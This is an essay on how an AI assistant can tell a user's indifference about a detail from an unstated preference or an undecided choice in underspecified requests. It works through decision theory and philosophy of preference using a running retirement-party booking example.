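# Telling what a user does not care about from what a user has not decided in underspecified requests

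## Why a request leaves details open

An underspecified request leaves out some details, so several different outcomes would fit it. Most requests to other people are like this, as are most requests to AI assistants, the chatbots and software agents that carry out instructions in ordinary language. Whoever receives such a request has to fill in the missing details. Some of them don't matter to the person asking. Others do, and that person may or may not have decided about them yet. An assistant that cannot tell these situations apart will ask its user about details that don't matter, make decisions the user would rather have made, or both.

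Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Book a venue for my colleague's retirement evening, about 20 people, under £1,000." The request specifies the occasion, the rough number of guests and a price limit, but not the colour of the napkins, the food or the character of the evening. These are *open details*, features of the outcome that the request leaves unspecified.

Suppose the user does not care what colour the napkins are. Several guests are vegetarian, and the user wants food they can eat but did not think to write that down. The user is also torn between a quiet dinner, which would leave room for speeches and long conversations, and a lively party, which would be the better send-off.

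### Reasons for leaving things out

Leaving details out of a request is usually sensible. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) recalls Borges's story of cartographers whose map had to grow as large as the empire to become perfectly accurate. A written description that fixed every object, shadow and texture in a picture would have the same problem. According to the paper, a good prompt states what is essential and leaves the rest implicit, and people go wrong by "leaving the wrong things unsaid".

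Which details matter depends on what the result is for. M R and colleagues imagine a user who asks for an image of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating, or what kind of wood the table is. If the image is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more than the food. The colour of the napkins would matter too if the user's firm wanted its own colours in the photographs. So nobody can list details that users in general do not care about and leave those to the assistant.

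People also leave out details that they cannot yet supply. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature over many steps and writes a long report with citations. Where a researcher rewrote the query after reading an answer, they compared the first version with the last. Of 203 pairs, 176 had information in the last version that was missing from the first. Of those 176, the first version lacked a limit on scope (a period, place or population) in 45% of cases, the precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer, such as a criterion for comparison or a format, in 33%. About a fifth lacked more than one of these.

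Three people are a small sample, and because it includes only rewritten queries, it can't be used to estimate how often requests lack something important. The logs also don't show what the researchers wanted at the start, since the same queries can follow from different intentions. A researcher who adds "only studies since 2020" after reading a report may have wanted that all along, or may have decided it after seeing how much old work the report contained.

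### What the user's attitude to an open detail can be

*Indifference* is a definite attitude in which the user ranks the available values of a detail as equally good, so any of them will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats "better" and "equal in value to" as the two basic ways of comparing a pair of options, and indifference is the second. A user who is indifferent between white napkins (A) and blue napkins (B) has the attitude A ∼ B, where ∼ means "equal in value to".

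An *unstated preference* is one the user already has about an open detail but did not mention, such as wanting vegetarian food. The user considers A better than B, written A ≻ B, but the assistant does not know this.

An *unsettled detail* is one that the user would care about but has no settled preference on. In the example, the user does not yet prefer the quiet dinner to the lively party, prefer the party to the dinner, or consider them equally good. Standard decision theory does not allow for this, because it assumes *completeness*, the axiom that for any two options A and B, one of A ≻ B, A ∼ B and B ≻ A is true.

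Indifference and indecision are easy to confuse because in both cases the user has no favourite. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures (2017)*, a study of how a French university admissions platform could use applicants' rankings, treats indifference as information, since it places two options on the same level. It treats incomparability, where a ranking puts two options in no relation, as a lack of information. A procedure that treats incomparability as indifference therefore adds something the applicant never supplied, and the two can lead to different results. The small-improvement test uses the same distinction by adding a small bonus to one of two options to see whether that decides the choice.

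A gap in someone's ranking need not be a problem, though. The encyclopedia entry describes a person choosing among five objects who knows which one she likes best, so she has no reason to rank the other four. If the user already had a favourite restaurant in mind, they would never need to rank the other venues in town.

### Conflicted and unformed

A detail can be unsettled in two ways. It is *conflicted* when the user sees considerations on both sides but has not yet weighed them against each other, as with the choice between a dinner and a party. It is *unformed* when the user has not yet considered the detail or seen the options. For example, the user has never thought about whether the group should have a private room or a reserved area in a busy restaurant, but would care after seeing both.

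The user has probably never thought about napkin colour either. If they did, they would not care about it, whereas thinking about the private room would reveal a preference or a conflict. This distinction is awkward for an assistant because it depends on a reaction the user has not had yet.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives an everyday example of conflict. Barcelona has Gaudí's architecture and Lisbon is cheaper, and a person planning a holiday may find neither better without finding them equal. Wang's more serious example is Sartre's student, who must choose between fighting with the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even if the student knew exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare, the choice would still be hard. Wang concedes that a minority of philosophers disagree and think such choices are hard only because we don't know which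 option is better.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest description of a user who has not yet formed a preference. The user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and gets a draft in a neutral, formal tone. It feels wrong, but the user cannot say why and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what type of unique tone, but the user cannot answer because they have not yet formed a preference. They find a very emotional draft too much and a toned-down one too distant. After several more turns, they discover that they want a narrative that is emotionally restrained but still personally revealing.

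The encyclopedia's division of incomplete preferences helps explain how such a detail might get settled. Some gaps in a person's preferences can close in exactly one way, typically because the person lacks knowledge or has not reflected, and a complete ranking underlies the apparent gap. Some could close in several ways, and nothing determines in advance which. Others cannot close at all, typically because the options have advantages that the person cannot compare, as when someone is unable to choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

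Unformed details do not always come from a lack of reflection, and conflicted ones are not always gaps that cannot close. Wang holds that people often resolve conflicts by deliberating, without learning any new fact, so a conflict need not be permanent. An unformed preference may have no single answer for reflection to find. Kim and colleagues model users who are already disposed towards certain options and recognise them on sight. They acknowledge that in practice some users build their intent entirely during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. If the user would have been equally pleased with the private room or the busy restaurant, whichever the assistant showed first, then the assistant has partly created the preference it satisfies.

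The table sets the states side by side.

| State | In the example | What the user would say if asked | Is any choice acceptable? | What goes wrong if the assistant guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Napkin colour | "Whatever they have." | Yes | Nothing |
| Unstated preference | Vegetarian food | "Yes, some of us are vegetarian." | No | The booking misses a wish that one question would have brought out |
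| Unsettled, conflicted | Quiet dinner or lively party | "I keep going back and forth." | Doubtful: either choice gives up something the user values | The assistant settles the trade-off in the user's place |
| Unsettled, unformed | Private room or busy restaurant | "I hadn't thought about that." | Unknown until the user has considered the options | The user finds out too late what they wanted, or never learns that there was a choice |

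The answers in the third column come from an unusually candid user. A busy or polite one might reply "whatever you think" in every row. The "doubtful" in the fourth column also doesn't show how much is at stake. Wang thinks that picking arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona is entirely appropriate, whereas a coin toss would be out of place for Sartre's student. The stakes of a retirement evening lie between the two, presumably closer to those of choosing a city, although the evening happens only once and the colleague will remember it.

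### Ambiguous words and missing facts

Underspecification differs from ambiguous wording, which has more than one meaning. If the user had asked for "a club", the assistant might wonder whether that meant a nightclub or a golf club. "Venue" has one meaning that covers restaurants, pubs and village halls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker with three sisters in three cities who says they are going to visit "one of my sisters". The listener understands the words but does not know which city the speaker is going to.

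Context can settle a detail that the words leave open. The same entry gives the example "I ordered filet mignon", which does not specify whether the meat should arrive cooked or raw. A customer who gets it raw in a restaurant will protest "that's not what I meant", but a customer at the butcher's will not. For this reason, *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis (2026)* defines a request as underspecified when the request and its context together are not enough to determine which actions the user intends.

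Missing details are also harder to spot than double meanings. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that the competing readings of an ambiguous request are present in its wording, whereas nothing in the wording shows that a detail is missing, and a language model can assume a value without saying so and answer with confidence. They use "underspecified" more narrowly, for clearly stated problems that lack information about the case, and they explicitly exclude gaps in what the user intends.

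Usage elsewhere varies too. *LHAW (2026)*, a method for removing information from long tasks, reserves "underspecified" for requests that nobody could carry out without the missing information. The date of the retirement evening, which the user also forgot to mention, would count, but the choice between dinner and party would not, since an assistant can book either. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) uses the word more broadly. It counts ambiguous references as one type of underspecification (a question about "the Giants" may concern a football team or a baseball team) and an undetermined standard or preference as another (a request for the "best" smartwatches). Estimates of how common underspecification is are therefore hard to compare across studies, and a high estimate may mostly reflect unclear names and dates.

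A user may also leave a detail open because they don't know a fact, such as whether the Italian restaurant has step-free access or is available on the Friday. The assistant can find this out with a telephone call. Wen and colleagues argue that research agents should learn to separate uncertainty that further searching can resolve from missing information that only the user can supply. A detail the user has not decided does not fit neatly into either category, because searching cannot resolve it and the user cannot supply the answer yet.

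Ignorance can look like conflict. The user may hesitate between dinner and a party only because they do not know whether the colleague hates loud music, in which case asking the colleague's partner would settle the matter. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the user knew every relevant fact. If they would then immediately have a preference, ignorance was the obstacle. If they would still be torn after learning that the colleague enjoys both kinds of evening, the detail is conflicted.

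### What an assistant is supposed to match

The researcher Paul Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an assistant is aligned with a user's intent when it is trying to do what the user wants. *How Agents Ask for Permission (2026)*, a survey of permission systems for AI agents, describes the aim as making the agent's actions adhere to the user's goals and values. An assistant that books a steakhouse for a vegetarian because it sincerely believes everyone eats meat meets Christiano's standard but not the survey's.

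Both definitions refer to something the user wants. In the vegetarian food example, the user wants something specific, and the assistant can find it out by asking. In the napkin example, the user wants no particular colour, which seems harmless because every colour belongs to the satisfaction set, the set of all outcomes that would count as what the user wanted. In the dinner or party example, it is unclear what the assistant should try to match. *Safeguarding LLM Agents* refers to the one sequence of actions that the user wants, and a user who is still torn does not have one in mind.

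*How Systems Treat Intent (2026)*, a review of 198 interactive systems, observes that, given the same underspecified request, some systems propose a single reading for the user to revise, while others offer several alternatives. Whether or not they mean to, the designers of these systems make different assumptions about what the user knows. A single proposal suits a user who has a preference and will recognise a mistake. Alternatives would seem to suit a user who has not yet formed a preference, but they waste the time of a user who does not care.

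Two questions remain. If a request looks the same whether the user doesn't care about a detail, has a preference they didn't state, or hasn't decided, how could an assistant or anyone else tell which is the case? And does an assistant need a determinate intent, a definite fact about what the user wants, only where the user hasn't decided, or for napkins as well?

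## How formal theory separates indifference from indecision

Economists have the same problem with choices that an assistant has with requests. When someone takes A instead of B, the choice alone doesn't show whether that person preferred A, considered the two equal, or had not decided which was better. Since the 1950s, economists have proposed several ways to separate these cases, and the more recent ones start from a ranking that may leave some pairs of options uncompared.

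### A ranking with gaps

Preference (≻) and indifference (∼) can both be defined from one relation, A ≽ B, which means the user considers A at least as good as B. The user prefers A if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent if both hold. The completeness axiom rules out the remaining case, in which neither holds.

Theorists who drop completeness normally keep transitivity, so if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. They can no longer infer indifference from the absence of a preference, and "best option" can now mean two different things. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, distinguish a *maximum*, which is at least as good as every other available option, from a *maximal* option, which no other available option beats. With complete preferences, these are the same. If the user is torn between the quiet dinner and the lively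 party, both are maximal and neither is a maximum.

Completeness makes it easier to learn preferences from behaviour. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that under this axiom, a person who chooses A over B shows that they consider A at least as good. Without the axiom, the choice may not show this, because a user who has to book something tonight will book the dinner or the party even if they haven't decided between them.

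Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, give each person two rankings. The first contains only the comparisons the person is sure of, such as a certain $10 over a certain $5. It is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. The second records what the person picks from every pair, including the hard ones, so it is complete but may contain cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. An observer sees only the second ranking, so a booking that the user approved in a hurry may not reflect a comparison the user is sure of.

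### One score for each way of valuing the evening

A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for better options. A single function can represent a complete ranking of finitely many options. It cannot represent a ranking that leaves some pairs of options uncompared, because for any two numbers, either they are equal or one is larger.

The usual solution is a set of functions, U. The user considers A at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set agrees:

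A ≽ B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U.

Nishimura and Ok describe the sure ranking as a unanimity ordering, like that of a board of directors that prefers one plan to another only if no member objects. The user is indifferent between A and B if every function scores them the same, and prefers A if at least one function scores A higher and none scores B higher. The user is undecided if one function scores A higher and another scores B higher.

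Suppose the user values an evening in two ways, one that puts intimacy first and one that puts fun first. The quiet dinner scores 8 for intimacy and 3 for fun, and the party scores 4 and 7. The functions disagree, so neither option is at least as good as the other. Now add a bonus worth 1 on both scales to the dinner, perhaps a free dessert. It scores 9 and 4, and the party is still ahead on fun. The bonus has to exceed 4 before the dinner is better on both scales. (At exactly 4 the options tie on fun and the dinner leads on intimacy, which the definition already counts as a preference.)

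White and cream napkins each score 5 on both scales. Even the smallest bonus to either colour puts it ahead on both and decides the choice.

This works only if the bonus counts under every function. If the functions measured only intimacy and fun, a discount on the dinner would raise neither score, so no discount could settle the choice. Each function is therefore better understood as a complete way of valuing the evening, including its price.

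Suppose an assistant combines the two scales into one, giving intimacy a weight of w and fun a weight of 1 − w. The dinner then scores 3 + 5w and the party 7 − 3w, so the dinner wins if w is above one half and the party wins if it is below. If the assistant weights the scales equally, it would record a tie at 5.5, and a bonus of 1 to either option would break the tie, 6.5 to 5.5. The assistant would then represent the choice between dinner and party in the same way as the choice between white and cream napkins.

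A user who is undecided over only a small set of weights can respond to a bonus exactly as an indifferent user would, unless the bonus is also very small. Suppose the user has narrowed the weight on intimacy to between 0.4 and 0.6 but can't narrow it further. The dinner is behind by 0.8 at one end of this range and ahead by 0.8 at the other, so the user is undecided, but a bonus of 1 puts the dinner ahead across the whole range.

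The same set of functions can represent a conflicted user or one whose preference is still unformed. Ok and Tserenjigmid mention both sources of indecision: a person may lack information about the options or about their own tastes, or the options may have several attributes that are hard to compare. The functions stand for considerations the user already recognises when the user is torn about the dinner, and for tastes the user might turn out to have when the user has never thought about a private room. A test based on these functions can therefore at best separate indifference from indecision, and cannot tell the two kinds of indecision apart.

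### The small-improvement test

The idea of adding a bonus comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it informally in 1954 as a way to recognise indifference. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, turned it into a theorem. He starts from the fact that an indifferent person still has to choose something. If the user orders white napkins, an observer can't tell whether they prefer white or just named a colour. But if the user was indifferent, any discount on the cream napkins should make them choose cream, and any discount on the white ones should make them choose white. If the user prefers white, a small enough discount on cream won't change their choice.

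Danan assumes that people's tastes are complete, so his theorem separates indifference from preference but does not cover indecision. The theorem also requires that small changes to an option have small effects on how much the person likes it, and that every option have a slightly better variant, which adding a little money usually provides.

If preferences can have gaps, adding the bonus to each option in turn has three possible outcomes. If whichever option has the bonus wins each time, the user was indifferent. If the same option wins both times, the user preferred it. If neither bonus settles the choice, the user was undecided.

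Philosophers use the same reasoning to argue about value itself. Rabinowicz recounts a version about two artists, x and y, neither of whom seems better. To find out whether they are equally good, we imagine a third artist, x+, who closely resembles x but is slightly better. If x and y were equal, x+ would have to be better than y. If x+ does not seem better than y, then x and y were not equal.

The argument works because indifference is transitive and indecision is not. In the example, the user is undecided between the party and the plain dinner, and between the party and the dinner with dessert, but definitely prefers the dinner with dessert to the plain one. If "undecided" meant "equal", both dinners would equal the party and therefore each other, so the user could not prefer one of them.

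The test is hard to carry out because an observer can't tell from a single choice that neither bonus settles the choice. Suppose the user picks the party, hears about the free dessert and picks the party again. They may prefer the party, or they may still be undecided and have kept their first answer because nothing gave them a reason to change it. To tell these apart, the observer needs evidence beyond one forced choice, such as what the user chooses from other sets of options or whether they decline to choose when allowed to.

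### What happens when one option replaces the other

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, separate indifference from indecision by using choices from other sets of options. As Ok and Tserenjigmid restate the criterion, a person is indifferent between two options only if any third option that beats or loses to one does the same against the other. In terms of choice, replacing one with the other in a *menu*, a set of available options, must never change which of the remaining options the person would be willing to take.

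The function room of a local pub scores 6 for intimacy and 2 for fun. The dinner (8 and 3) beats it on both scales, so a user offered the dinner and the pub would never choose the pub. If the party (4 and 7) replaces the dinner, the user could choose the pub because it is more intimate than the party. The user is therefore not indifferent between the dinner and the party, since swapping them changes whether the pub can be chosen. The user is indifferent between white and cream napkins, which both score 5 and 5, because swapping them would not change how any third colour compares.

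The small-improvement test is the special case in which the third option is an improved version of one of the first two. For example, the dinner with the dessert beats the plain dinner but not the party. Eliaz and Ok's criterion is more general because an ordinary alternative from the list of venues may also serve as the third option.

The criterion can detect indecision only when some third option separates the two. If the dinner and the party were the only options, it would class the user as indifferent between them. Eliaz and Ok build this into a condition called *regularity*, which requires that options with identical rankings against everything else count as indifferent. According to *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016), the condition puts no further restriction on which choices the theory can explain. So when no third option separates the two, the theory treats the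 user as indifferent by convention, without evidence from the user's choices.

The criterion also means giving up a standard consistency requirement. Under the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, a person who takes the party and rejects the dinner in one menu should never take the dinner in another menu that includes the party. An undecided user who is willing to take any unbeaten option breaks this rule. Offered only the dinner and the party, the user might take either. If the menu also includes the dinner with dessert, the user will reject the plain dinner but might still take the party. Eliaz and Ok replace the axiom with a weaker one that permits this.

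Ok and Tserenjigmid extend the approach to people who choose differently on different occasions. A user who arranges many such evenings might choose the party half the time when the alternative is either dinner, but always choose the dinner with the dessert over the plain one. No complete ranking produces this pattern, because the party would have to rank equal to both dinners even though one dinner ranks above the other.

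They state the difference as two conditions on choices from menus. If choices vary only because of indifference, any option on a menu that the person would take against *some* option they choose there must also be choosable there. If indecision is also possible, this must hold only for an option that the person would take against *every* option they choose there. The person would take the plain dinner against the party but not against the improved dinner, so only the first condition requires the plain dinner to be choosable from the three-option menu. It is not choosable there, so indifference alone cannot explain the choices.

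These conditions depend only on whether a person ever chooses an option, not on how often. Someone who takes white napkins over cream 99 times in 100 passes the test for indifference, although Ok and Tserenjigmid think that this person more plausibly prefers white and occasionally slips. They also discuss people who have a favourite but sometimes try something else. They recommend treating the conditions as necessary but not sufficient for simple indifference. In the running example, there are no frequencies to measure because the colleague retires only once.

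### Declining to choose

Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, allows people to choose none of the options. He begins with a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, could not decide between them and bought neither. Schelling would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

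In Gerasimou's model of indecision, a person takes an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. The person is indifferent between two options if, whenever both are on the menu and they are willing to take one, they are also willing to take the other. They are undecided if they never take either one while the other is available. In every other case, they prefer one of the two.

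With the scores above, the user takes either colour when offered white and cream napkins, but takes nothing when offered the dinner and the party. A bonus of 1 to the dinner doesn't change this, because the dinner still scores lower than the party on fun. A bonus of 5 raises the dinner's scores to 13 and 8, so the user books it.

The two criteria differ mainly in what an undecided person does. Eliaz and Ok's undecided user picks any option that no other option beats, and shows indecision through inconsistent choices. Gerasimou's picks nothing when undecided, and the choices they do make satisfy the weak axiom. His criterion needs no regularity condition or third option, because refusing to choose between the dinner and the party is enough to distinguish that indecision from indifference about the napkins. But it works only if the user can refuse, and a user who has told the assistant to book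 something by five o'clock has given up that option.

Deferring also protects undecided people from swapping their way to a worse option. Suppose an undecided user who accepts any unbeaten option has booked the dinner with the dessert. They agree to swap it for the party, since neither is better, and later swap the party for the plain dinner for the same reason, losing the dessert and getting nothing in return. Gerasimou cites earlier work by Michael Mandler, who proposed using such sequences as evidence of indecision. If a series of swaps between options with no preference between them leaves someone with something strictly better or worse than they started with, they must have been undecided at some point. Swaps between options a person is indifferent between, such as white and cream napkins, never have this effect.

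Deferral also has a drawback, because having no venue is presumably worse than either evening. Gerasimou regards this as compatible with his model and mentions evidence that people sometimes prefer not to make a difficult choice if they expect to regret it or blame themselves afterward.

People also decline to choose when nothing is good enough or when there is too much to go through. Gerasimou models each cause separately, and comparing the models' predictions for different menus would help to tell the causes apart.

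| Why the user declines | Offered the dinner alone | Offered dinner and party | Offered both, plus an evening better than either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Takes it | Declines | Takes the better evening |
| Neither is good enough | Declines | Declines | Takes the better evening if it is good enough |
| The choice is too complex | Takes it | Declines | Declines |

The prediction in the last cell is the weakest. Gerasimou acknowledges that an outstanding option can help people choose from a menu they had found overwhelming, and his model of overload cannot explain that. His model of indecision has some laboratory support. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) finds that it explains the behavior of most subjects in one group better than standard rational choice does.

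### Bonuses that fail for other reasons

A bonus can also fail to create a preference because the user doesn't notice it. Suppose the user values napkins on a single scale but notices only differences of more than 2. White and cream both score 5. A bonus of 1 raises white to 6, but the user sees no difference. Someone running the small-improvement test would then wrongly conclude that the user is undecided.

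Ok and Tserenjigmid analyse such preferences with a ranking that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which one option ranks above another only if its utility is higher by more than a fixed threshold. They show that two well-known models of variable choice lead to rankings of this form, including Amos Tversky's model, in which people eliminate options attribute by attribute. A ranking inferred from choices can therefore leave the same pairs of options unranked whether the person compared several attributes or could not see small differences.

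Checking that the user notices the bonus, by offering the same option with and without it, isn't quite enough. Suppose white scores 5, cream scores 6 and the bonus is 2.5. The user notices the bonus when comparing white plus the bonus (7.5) with plain white (5), but not when comparing it with cream (6), because that gap is only 1.5. Adding the bonus to cream instead does decide the choice, since 8.5 is well above 5.

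This holds generally because one of the two options must be level or ahead to begin with, and a noticeable bonus to that option gives it a noticeable lead. So if the user notices the bonus but adding it to either option doesn't settle the choice, a threshold on a single scale cannot explain why the choice is unsettled. This is the case with the dinner and the party. The user can tell 9 and 4 from 8 and 3, but adding 1 to the dinner leaves it behind on fun, and adding 1 to the party leaves it behind on intimacy. The precaution assumes that the threshold is the same for every comparison, but people may notice a free dessert easily when comparing two dinners and lose track of it when comparing a dinner with a party.

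A firm preference can also make a bonus ineffective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes James Griffin's notion of trumping, in which any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of another. If feeding the vegetarian guests trumps good music for this user, no improvement in the band will make them choose a steakhouse. The user has decided, even though some philosophers call such values incommensurable. Adding the bonus to each option in turn shows this, because the user chooses the restaurant with vegetarian food both times.

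The conclusion of the philosophical argument is also disputed. *The small improvement argument* (2008) claims that the argument does not distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words such as "better than".

### On a par, or not yet resolved

Suppose the user notices the bonus, but adding it to either option doesn't make them prefer that option. The set of functions describes this result as disagreement between ways of valuing the evening, but doesn't explain what the disagreement is.

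Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation in addition to "better than", "worse than" and "equally good". On this reading, the dinner and the party are on a par, and a small bonus does not settle the choice because parity, unlike equality, can survive a small improvement to one option. The user may have finished thinking. There is no undiscovered preference for the bonus to reveal, and repeating the test after a week of reflection should give the same result as long as the options and the user's values stay the same.

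Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, with a mathematical proof, that parity cannot be represented by giving each option a range of values instead of a number and calling two options on a par when their ranges overlap. The running example shows a simpler problem with ranges. If the plain dinner has the range 3 to 8 and the dinner with the dessert has the range 4 to 9, the ranges overlap, so the user would have no preference between a dinner and the same dinner with a free dessert. The set of functions avoids this mistake because it compares the two dinners one function at a time.

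Isaac Levi, in *Hard Choices* (1986), interprets the same cases as unresolved conflicts between values. Each of the three ordinary relations remains admissible until the person resolves the conflict. In the earlier example, if the user has not settled how much intimacy matters compared with fun, some admissible weights make the dinner better, others make the party better, and a weight of one half makes them equal. A bonus of 1 moves the point of equality from one half to three eighths, but all three results are still possible. On this view, the bonus's failure to settle the comparison is evidence that the user has something left to resolve. If they later settle on a weight of 0.7 for intimacy, the dinner wins 6.5 to 4.9 without the bonus.

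The two readings therefore predict the same result for the first test but may differ on a second. If the user has had time to think and now has a definite preference, Levi's account fits well, while a defender of parity would have to say that the options were never on a par or that the user's values changed. If the bonus still doesn't produce a preference, parity becomes more plausible, but the user may not have resolved the conflict yet. The comparison is fair only if the user learned nothing new about the two evenings or the colleague's tastes between the tests.

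## Whether intent must be determinate only for unsettled details

Suppose an assistant knows that its user doesn't care which napkins are used and is torn between a dinner and a party. It books the dinner with white napkins. If someone asks the user whether the assistant did what they wanted, the user can say yes about the napkins, but there may be no true answer about the dinner. This suggests that a fact about what the user wanted was missing only where the user hadn't decided. That is mostly right but needs some corrections.

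### One satisfaction set or several

The argument starts from the satisfaction set, S. An outcome here is a whole evening, including the venue, the food, the napkins and every other detail.

1. The user's intent fixes which outcomes belong to S. The assistant has done what the user wanted if the evening it arranges is in S.
2. If the user is indifferent about the napkins, changing their colour never moves an evening into or out of S. For every way x of filling in the rest, (x, white) is in S if and only if (x, cream) is in S.
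3. The intent is then unspecific, because S contains evenings with napkins of either colour. It is still determinate, because there is one set and every evening is either in it or outside it.
4. If the user hasn't settled on a dinner or a party, there are several candidate sets. D contains only dinners and P contains only parties. Nothing about the user makes either of them the right one.
5. The dinner that the assistant booked is in D and outside P, so no fact determines whether the assistant did what the user wanted.
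6. Only an unsettled detail therefore leaves that question without an answer.

With the vegetarian food, there is one set, which excludes the steakhouse, and the assistant merely doesn't know this.

The assistant can manage without a fact about which colour of napkin the user wants, but it still relies on the fact that any colour will do. The argument therefore doesn't show that the assistant needs no facts about the napkins at all.

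In the lecture *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, the philosopher John MacFarlane (2020) draws the same distinction using two brands of toothpaste. He borrows Allan Gibbard's idea of a *hyperplan*, a plan that leaves nothing undecided in any possible circumstance. For each circumstance, a hyperplan gives the set of options it permits. An ordinary state of mind corresponds to all the hyperplans compatible with it. If a shopper is undecided between Crest and Colgate, some of these hyperplans permit only Crest and others only Colgate. If the shopper is indifferent, they all permit both.

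According to MacFarlane, a shopper who is indifferent between brands disagrees with someone who insists on one, but an undecided shopper does not. Likewise, our user doesn't care what color the napkins are, and so disagrees with a friend who insists on white. But the user is still undecided about the party, and so doesn't yet disagree with a friend who insists on having one.

The argument concerns a user who still has something to resolve. A user who has finished thinking and finds the dinner and the party on a par, in Chang's sense, may be willing to accept either. Both evenings then belong to S, even though a free dessert would not decide the choice. So there need not be several candidate sets when neither bonus settles the choice.

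### Picking and choosing

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, in *Picking and Choosing* (1977), name what an assistant does in each case. As Sunstein quotes them in *Picking vs. Choosing*, a person chooses when the act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences" over the alternatives, and picks when there are no such differences. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a bowl of apparently identical candies from which you may take only one. You would rather have one than none, but you have no reason to take any particular candy.

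An assistant that orders white napkins chooses for the user without overriding any of the user's reasons. It cannot choose between the dinner and the party in the same way, because the user has reasons for each. Piggins and Salles (2007) call such cases "instances of indeterminacy". An assistant that books the dinner has either decided for itself how to weigh intimacy against fun or ignored both.

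Some philosophers use "picking" more widely. In *The Concept of Picking*, a person picks whenever reasons don't single out one option. That could include the hard cases discussed in *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025), where reasons support each option but comparing the options doesn't settle which to choose. In this wider sense, an assistant could pick the party. That might be reasonable if the deadline is near, but it wouldn't make the party what the user wanted.

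Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser allow that it can be rational to pick a hotel to save the effort of comparing hotels, even when a comparison would have revealed reasons to prefer one. So a user who says "just take the first one" about venues may still have preferences between them.

### Partial plans

Someone might object that there is only one satisfaction set in the dinner case too. The user intends to hold a retirement evening and has decided nothing further. A dinner and a party both count as retirement evenings, so both are in S and the assistant can't choose wrongly.

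Plans are unfinished in this way. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in over time. MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, describes someone who plans to go to Berlin but hasn't decided between the train and the bus. Later deciding on the bus isn't a change of mind, because the firmer plan doesn't conflict with the earlier one. By the same reasoning, a user who later settles on a party hasn't changed their mind either.

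But a dinner can be compatible with an unfinished plan without the plan permitting it. White napkins will be fine however the user completes the plan, while some ways of completing it rule out the dinner. The user has left the decision about dinner for later, and an assistant that books it makes that decision for them.

MacFarlane's traveller probably hasn't decided which foot to put on the bus first either, and never will. So one plan can have both gaps that the person means to fill and gaps that will never matter to them, and a sentence such as "I'm going to Berlin" doesn't show which are which.

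### What a request leaves unsaid

*Specifying Desires* (Fara 2012) gives the best-known reason not to assume that users don't care about the details they leave out. In its example, it is true that Fiona wants to catch a fish, but a poisoned minnow would not satisfy her desire, because she wants an edible fish big enough for a meal. Her desire is more specific than the report of it. Likewise, the user who asked for a venue for 20 people under £1,000 does not want just any venue that fits that description. A restaurant with a broken boiler would be no use, although the request does not exclude it.

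Fara's case rests on an intuition about whether Fiona would get what she wants. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, try to replace the intuition with an argument from behaviour. Millie wants to drink milk, but she has no inclination to drink the only milk in her refrigerator, which is spoiled. People are generally disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, so if any milk would satisfy Millie's desire, she would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk. Her desire must therefore be for milk of certain kinds.

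Grant and Phillips-Brown introduce Trina to answer a possible objection, that Millie does have some disposition to drink the spoiled milk but her wish not to be ill outweighs it. Trina wants a tree planted to hide her neighbour's plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*, but only bonsais are available. If someone offered to plant one for free and without any trouble to her, she would not mind, but she would not care either. She has no competing desire, yet she does nothing to get a bonsai. They contrast her indifference with the ambivalence of Portia, who longs for a Porsche but fears bankruptcy. Trina's indifference does not put a bonsai in the satisfaction set for her original wish, because a bonsai would not hide the statue.

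A user can be indifferent between two outcomes that both fail, so indifference doesn't mean that "any of them will do". If every restaurant in town is closed on the Friday, the user may not care which one the assistant tries to book, but none of those bookings would give them an evening out. Indifference guarantees only that the two outcomes both succeed or both fail, and something else must determine which.

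Not everyone accepts this account of desire. In *Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (2023), Farokhi defends the standard view, on which Jamie's desire for a Persian rug is satisfied if and only if Jamie has a Persian rug. Grant and Phillips-Brown report that David Braun and Jesse Prinz distinguish satisfying a desire from satisfying the person who has it. On that view, spoiled milk would satisfy one of Millie's desires but leave Millie dissatisfied. *Underspecifying Desires* (2023) sides with Fara, arguing that getting what we say someone wants may be necessary but not sufficient to satisfy their desire.

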